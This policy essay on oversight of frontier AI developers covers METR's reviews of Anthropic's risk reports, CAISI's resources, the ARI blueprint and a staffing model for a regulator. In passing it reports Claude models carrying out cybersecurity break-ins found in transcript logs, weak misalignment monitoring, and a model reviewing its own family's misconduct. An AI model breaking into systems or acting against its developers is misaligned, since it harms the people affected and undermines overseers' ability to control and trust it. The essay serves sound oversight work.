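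The door plug case shows that moving a check from a company to the government may achieve little if the check comes too late to find the fault. The FAA has good reason to send its inspectors to earlier stages of production, where they can see work before other parts cover it. A regulator with few staff should assign them to the decisions where independence matters most, such as whether a late design change is safe enough when rejecting it would delay a profitable product.

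Sometimes neither the company's reviewers nor the government's can check a hazard reliably. In those cases, changing who inspects the product won't make it safe, so the regulator has to restrict the activity itself, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

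## What AI developers and their regulator would have to provide

The FAA could take certification back from Boeing because its inspectors knew how to check an aircraft and the company had to let them. No US agency has both the expertise and the legal power to check a frontier developer's systems in this way. The nearest equivalent is a series of reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit evaluator that has no legal powers and sees only what the company agrees to share.

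### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part about models acting against their developers' intentions, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

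The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public report could have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no redactions.

A verdict that a model is safe because its abilities are limited goes out of date as models improve. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

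That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave much more access. METR's staff studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to hear about such a disagreement at once.

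The public saw little of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not a good reason to withhold them from a regulator with secure computers and cleared staff.

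Better access would not be enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could prove false. A reviewer can therefore judge whether a company's argument is coherent and whether its controls work in a test, but cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

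### What developers would have to provide

The law would have to require developers to give reviewers access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious, because even a small team can sample a company's records, but only while the company shares them.

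Reviewers need the exact version of the model that the developer plans to use, with and without its safeguards, so that they can test whether the safeguards work and what the model could do if they failed. Reviewers also need the training and testing records, including those of tests that the developer abandoned.

Anthropic's experience shows why developers should keep complete logs. The log search that found Claude's first three break-ins missed some transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth break-in from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, the evidence of that break-in would already have been gone.

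The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found no other case as serious. No human team could read that many, but Claude was looking for misconduct by Claude models, so a regulator should use a different tool to search a sample that includes transcripts the filter discarded.

Developers should report incidents directly to the regulator, under deadlines like those in the break-in rule described earlier. They should not wait for the consortium to decide whether an incident was serious.

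A named officer should sign for each release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require every developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Thomas suggests that officers who sign off on evaluations hold a licence from the industry body, so that they have a professional reputation outside the company to protect. The officer could certify that the tested version is the one in use, that the logs are complete and that the reviewers received every failed test. Chief executives also signed Responsible Care reports, so a signature is useful only if someone checks the certified claims against the records.

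Employees must also be able to speak to reviewers without risking their jobs. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it called a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company's complaint was about how communication with the evaluator METR was handled. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

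A law could let staff answer an accredited reviewer's questions without asking a manager, and could ban retaliation against those who do. The ban would be hard to enforce if the regulator never heard of dismissals, so developers could be required to report every dismissal from their safety teams. The regulator could then compare the names with its confidential list of people whom reviewers had interviewed, without the company learning who had talked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, argues that people determined to game a set of rules always can, so safety also depends on a company's culture. Protecting people who speak up is one of the few ways a law can help with that culture.

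### What the consortium would have to provide

The consortium needs full-time technical staff who report to its board, instead of reviewers on loan from the developers. Thomas would also separate the people who check compliance from those who design the tests, so that examiners have no reason to defend a faulty test.

The consortium's staff need penalties they can impose quickly, such as withholding a certificate or ordering extra tests. Thomas would let the supervising agency punish the consortium for neglecting enforcement, which would give its managers a reason to use those penalties against a powerful member.

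The regulator should receive the consortium's full findings, including failed reviews, reviews that a developer cut short and objections from individual reviewers. It would learn less from an agreed summary that hid disagreements between reviewers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for example, reports that METR's team disagreed among themselves about some of the November findings.

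Earlier drafts of the consortium's reviews would also be useful to the regulator. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it published both its original and updated reviews and described the differences. By comparing drafts, the regulator could see whether reviewers had softened a finding after talking to the developer, and ask whether new evidence or pressure had changed their minds.

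### What CAISI has and lacks

The regulator needs experts with security clearances, computers on which to run the models, the ability to repeat the consortium's tests, the power to take over the reviews, and a budget that continues even if support in Congress falls. CAISI has some expertise but very little else on this list.

IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers it inadequate. The Associated Press reported a budget of $10 million. Neither sum would pay for much computing or many specialists. CAISI also has no basis in statute, as the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out, so an administration could reorganise or shrink it without Congress changing the law.

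CAISI's leadership has been unstable. A director appointed in April lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters hope closer ties to the White House will bring CAISI influence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings.

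CAISI has also stopped publishing its safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If it resumed publishing on a fixed schedule, outsiders could at least notice when a result was missing.

Congress has shown some interest in strengthening CAISI. A House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

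Pay is a separate obstacle. Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. Thomas would have an industry-funded body pay a good AI engineer $1 million, about four times as much. The alternative is a government-funded laboratory with its own pay rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor one. Such a laboratory could repeat a consortium's tests without depending on the consortium for staff.

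### The ARI blueprint

ARI gives the industry much less authority than Thomas does. Developers would contribute evidence and advice, but the regulator would write the standards and could not lower the level of safety from one review cycle to the next.

| Question | ARI's blueprint | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | The regulator | The industry body, with the agency's approval |
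| Who examines developers? | Government at first, joined later by accredited private verifiers | Mainly the industry body's staff |
| Who imposes penalties? | Government alone | The industry body for lighter ones, the agency for severe ones |
| Which developers are covered? | Those that train a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and spend $100 million a year on training | Those with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations |

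ARI separates two judgements that many proposals combine. A private verifier may eventually answer the technical question of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but ARI would always leave the government to decide the public policy question of whether that framework is good enough.

Private verifiers would enter in stages, one type of risk at a time. At first the government would do every examination. Once the regulator certified that there were enough qualified verifiers, each developer would face one examination by the government and another by a verifier the developer chose. In the last stage, a second verifier, chosen by the government, would replace the government's examiners in most cases, but the government would permanently keep doing a share of the examinations.

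This design would produce unusually good evidence. In the middle stage the regulator would in effect repeat every private review, so before relying on the verifiers it could measure how much they missed. In the last stage it could compare verifiers chosen by developers with those it had assigned, which would show whether letting companies choose their own verifiers leads to leniency in AI, as it did in Gujarat.

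The drawback is that the government has to be ready first. ARI expects private help to become necessary eventually because of the volume of work, not because the government lacks competence. Thomas thinks Congress will never pay enough for the government to become competent. CAISI's present condition supports Thomas's view, but higher pay and more funding could change that, and the cost may be modest.

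### An illustrative first year

A worked example gives a rough answer to Obernolte's question about what CAISI would need. All of its inputs are assumptions.

Six developers make 24 major releases in a year. The consortium reviews every release. The regulator repeats eight of those reviews, chosen at random, and also tests all 24 models for help with biological and chemical weapons, because a single mistake there could be catastrophic.

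Suppose that five of the consortium's 24 reviews missed a serious fault in a developer's safety controls, and that the regulator checks eight of the 24 at random. Of the 735,471 ways to choose those eight, 75,582 include none of the five. The regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake if its inspectors catch every fault in the reviews they check. If they catch only half, the chance falls to 61 per cent.

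Repeating eight reviews would probably not uncover all five faulty ones. On average, the eight would include fewer than two of them, so more than three would remain hidden unless the first discovery led inspectors to the others.

The staffing estimates assume that a full review takes nine people four weeks and that a full-time employee works 44 weeks a year. Developers tend to release models close together. Even if the 24 releases fell at random, the chance of at least one month having four or more would be more than 80%. To allow for such a month, the first two rows of the table include enough people to run two full repeats at once.

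| The regulator's work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests on all 24 releases | Three people for two weeks each | 6 |
| Eight full repeats | Nine people for four weeks each | 18 |
| Checks on controls and logs | Two examiners at each developer | 12 |
| Incident desk | One person on duty day and night | 5 |
| Computing, security, legal work and management | Rough allowance | 10 |
| Total | | 51 |

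The 18 people in the second row would spend only about a third of their time on repeats and could use the rest to write new test questions and follow up on faults. The consortium would need about 20 reviewers on average for its 24 reviews, and more in busy months.

If the 36 people who test models and examine developers earned $1 million each and the others $250,000, the regulator's salaries would come to about $40 million a year. Obernolte's $100 million would leave about $60 million for computing and other costs. If everyone earned $250,000, salaries would still cost nearly $13 million, more than CAISI's whole allocation as the Associated Press reports it. Even $40 million is a small sum for a federal programme, so pay rules are probably a bigger obstacle than the total cost.

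Recruitment and security clearances could easily take up most of the first year, so the regulator should fill the weapons-testing posts first. It might manage only three full repeats, which would still give it about an even chance of catching one of the five mistakes.

The plan has much less spare time if a review must finish within 30 days, the limit in both the government's voluntary vetting and Hassabis's proposal. If the regulator waited 20 days for the consortium's verdict, it would need about 25 people to repeat one review in the remaining ten. The two should therefore start on the same day, without seeing each other's results. Nine inspectors would then finish on day 28, leaving two days to hear the developer's reply and decide what to do, and a broken test or a disputed result would use up both days.

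METR's investigation of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. It covered the company's whole research effort, which is broader than one release, but it suggests how long outsiders need to understand a developer. Inspectors should therefore check monitoring, security and logs throughout the year, since several releases may depend on the same systems. They should keep the 30 days for testing the finished model.

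The regulator also needs the power to pause a developer's work. ARI would halt further development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate was resolved. Developers would object that an official could delay them indefinitely, so the law should require written reasons and a quick appeal. Some repeat tests could finish after release if the developer can still switch the model off, which isn't possible with a model that anyone can download.

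### Models that a release review would miss

Developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and METR links the company's faster progress to them. A review triggered by a product announcement would have come too late for all three. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than a public one.

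Current commitments on internal use are weak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that one of Anthropic's compliance frameworks has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. ARI and Thomas would both hold internal models to the same safety requirements as public ones.

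Outside reviewers have shown such checks are possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But internal models would add to the regulator's work. If each of the six developers had two more models a year that it never released, there would be 36 reviews. If five of those contained mistakes, a regulator that repeated eight reviews would have only a 74 per cent chance of finding one, and it would need to repeat 13 to get back above 90 per cent.

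A regulator also has to know that an internal model exists. ARI would require developers to report quarterly on how far AI is automating their research, and to give notice within four business days of discovering a major change. The reports would use figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that humans reviewed. A large training run that appeared in the computing records but not in the reports would warrant a visit from an examiner.

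Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the regulator can test one without the developer's permission. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after its release in June, according to NIST. A test after release can warn users and help them prepare, but if it goes badly, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. American developers should therefore have to complete the weapons tests before they publish any model files.

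Thomas proposes a register of approved open-weight models, tested at public expense. US businesses could offer only registered models and would have to attest that they had not weakened the models' safeguards. These rules should cover most companies, but not someone who runs a downloaded copy at home.

Foreign developers can stay outside the consortium, and Thomas would exclude them because foreign nationals can't get the clearances needed for sensitive tests. US cloud companies could host a foreign model only after the industry body had certified it. This would give the regulator some control over business use, but the regulator still couldn't interview the developer's staff or search its logs. In the long run, Thomas favours Google's proposal that each country test its own developers' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would work only if each government trusted the others'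 inspectors, just as a regulator that relies on an industry body has to trust that body.

### Whether the scheme would favour large firms

Established developers can afford compliance departments, and they may shape the tests around methods they already use. A newcomer may have one model and no other income, so a month's delay hurts it more than it hurts Google.

Thomas replies that the cost of taking part is small compared with the cost of frontier computing power. This is clearly right for the largest developers. But if six firms split the $40 million in salaries equally, each would pay about $6.7 million, nearly 7 per cent of the training budget of a firm that only just meets ARI's $100 million threshold. Fees should therefore rise with a developer's use of computing power, as they would under Thomas's levy. The regulator could also publish its test methods and let newcomers rehearse them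 early, though this would not remove the cost of waiting.

ARI's spending threshold protects small firms better than Thomas's because it exempts a company that trains a powerful model cheaply. But a cheap model can be as dangerous as an expensive one, and ARI expects better algorithms to let models match today's best with less computing power. ARI would have the regulator revise the computing threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Some small firms would then have to go through the same weapons tests as Google, and the fairest way to help them would be for the government to pay for the tests.
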